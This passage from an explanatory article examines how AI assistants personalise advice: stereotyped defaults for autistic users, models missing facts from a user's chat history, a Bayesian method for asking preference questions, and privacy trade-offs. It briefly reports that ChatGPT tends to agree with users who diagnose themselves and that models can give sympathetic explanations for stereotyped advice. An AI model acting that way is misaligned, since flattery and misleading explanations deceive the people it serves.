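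Suppose a survey found that 70% of autistic people would rather skip after-work drinks. An assistant that always advised autistic users to skip them would be right more often than wrong, but it would have replaced a default for everyone with a default for autistic people. The 30% who wanted to go might get worse advice than if they hadn't mentioned their autism. Several participants preferred to describe particular traits or needs instead of giving only a label, which leaves the assistant less to assume.

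A model's explanation can also make a presumption harder to spot. Participants first saw charts of how the advice had changed, and many assumed the models were biased or condescending. Some judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's stated reason, such as concern for the user's comfort. That might be justified when the reason is sound, but a model can also give a sympathetic explanation for stereotyped advice.

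Autistic users sometimes want the majority's reading. Ma and colleagues collected posts by autistic people who used ChatGPT to translate between their own communication style and that of non-autistic people. They pasted in confusing messages to find out what the sender might be implying, and they had it soften their drafts. One writer used it to turn an angry complaint about three ignored messages into a neutral request for a colleague to take the lead. A model with an accurate idea of what most people mean is well suited to both tasks, but the same default causes problems when the model uses it to interpret the user's own words.

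Translation also has risks. One person came to rely on ChatGPT for every email and called the result the "ultimate masking". Masking is the effort to hide autistic traits to fit in. Others warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with people who use it to diagnose themselves. The posts come from people who chose to write publicly about ChatGPT, so they show what kinds of benefit and harm occur, but not how common each is.

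### Learning about each user

In the opening example, remembering one correction per person removed nine tenths of the errors. Okite and colleagues found that models often fail to use relevant facts about a user even when they can consult past conversations that contain them. Their full benchmark has 1,936 questions whose best answers depend on the user's location, age, religion, health, profession or preferred style. Qwen3.5-27B gave a suitable answer 46% of the time with no information about the user, and 95% of the time when the prompt stated the relevant fact outright. It scored 74% when the prompt contained only the conversations that revealed the fact, but 49% when these were mixed into a history of 50 conversations.

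Longer histories usually require a search, and standard search methods look for past conversations that resemble the new question. A question about law schools doesn't much resemble a conversation about a biographical dictionary, so the search is likely to miss the clue. In histories of 200 conversations, one standard method placed a revealing conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time for questions about location, age and religion, compared with about 2.5% for five conversations chosen at random. Okite and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by selecting revealing conversations that were unlike the question and irrelevant ones that were similar to it, so real histories should be easier to search.

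An assistant can also ask users what they prefer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this with a new user and a limit of five questions. In its example, a physical therapist who wants clinical detail and a patient who wants plain advice both ask about the best treatment for lower back pain. The paper's method, CAPE, first uses the complete preferences of many other people to learn which preferences tend to go together. With a new user, it can ask the question that should reveal most about what kind of user this is, update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeat. It then predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

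Suppose half of the people who ask a medical question are specialists. Of these, 90% want technical terms and 80% want references, compared with 10% and 20% of everyone else. A user who asks for technical terms has a 90% chance of being a specialist. The probability that this user wants references therefore rises from 50% to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A method like CAPE could include references without asking about them.

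Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions and rewarded only at the end of each conversation. Answers produced with CAPE matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for the trained model. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, and the trained model did so 0% to 28% of the time. A model at 0% asks the same next question whatever the user has just said, so its questions follow a default, just as its answers might. CAPE's model of preferences had about 12,000 parameters and the trained model had 8 billion, so size doesn't explain CAPE's advantage.

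This is encouraging evidence for learning a prior from a population and then revising it for each person. But the users were simulated. The tasks were also clear, and users differed in how they wanted the answer presented, so the experiment didn't test whether CAPE could work out what an ambiguous request meant. Bose and colleagues also left out any aspect of an answer that fewer than three of a task's 50 users cared about, so the results don't show how well CAPE would find very rare preferences.

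CAPE's predictions can also repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. In the medical example, 26% of the people who want technical terms don't want references. If the assistant never asks about references, it will get this wrong for all of them, and it may do so again with every medical question. Asking badly can also make answers worse. In an earlier evaluation that Bose and colleagues cite, 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer.

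Personalisation also requires the people it helps to give up some privacy. In the opening example, the 20 users whom the default doesn't fit have to reveal where they live to get answers as good as the other 80 get without doing so. This loss of privacy is more serious when the relevant fact is a diagnosis or a religion. One of Wohn and colleagues' participants said they might mention autism only in a temporary chat, so that it wouldn't affect later answers. The researchers propose that disclosure should be voluntary and easy to undo, and that users should know how the system will use what they reveal. But making disclosure voluntary offers limited protection if models can infer personal attributes from topics such as food, as the probing experiments described earlier suggest.

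Personalisation can require a model to infer a user's religion, as a question from Okite and colleagues' benchmark shows. An imaginary user had once mentioned the dome of "my neighborhood masjid", or mosque, and later asked for interesting tacos to make. Gemini 3 Flash suggested a beer batter, which counted as a failure because the user was Muslim. To pass, the model would have had to work that out from the passing remark and apply it to the recipe. Some people would appreciate that, while others would find it intrusive, and a visitor who had only admired the mosque would get advice meant for someone else. The assistant could instead ask whether the user avoids any ingredients and adapt the recipe without recording the user's religion.
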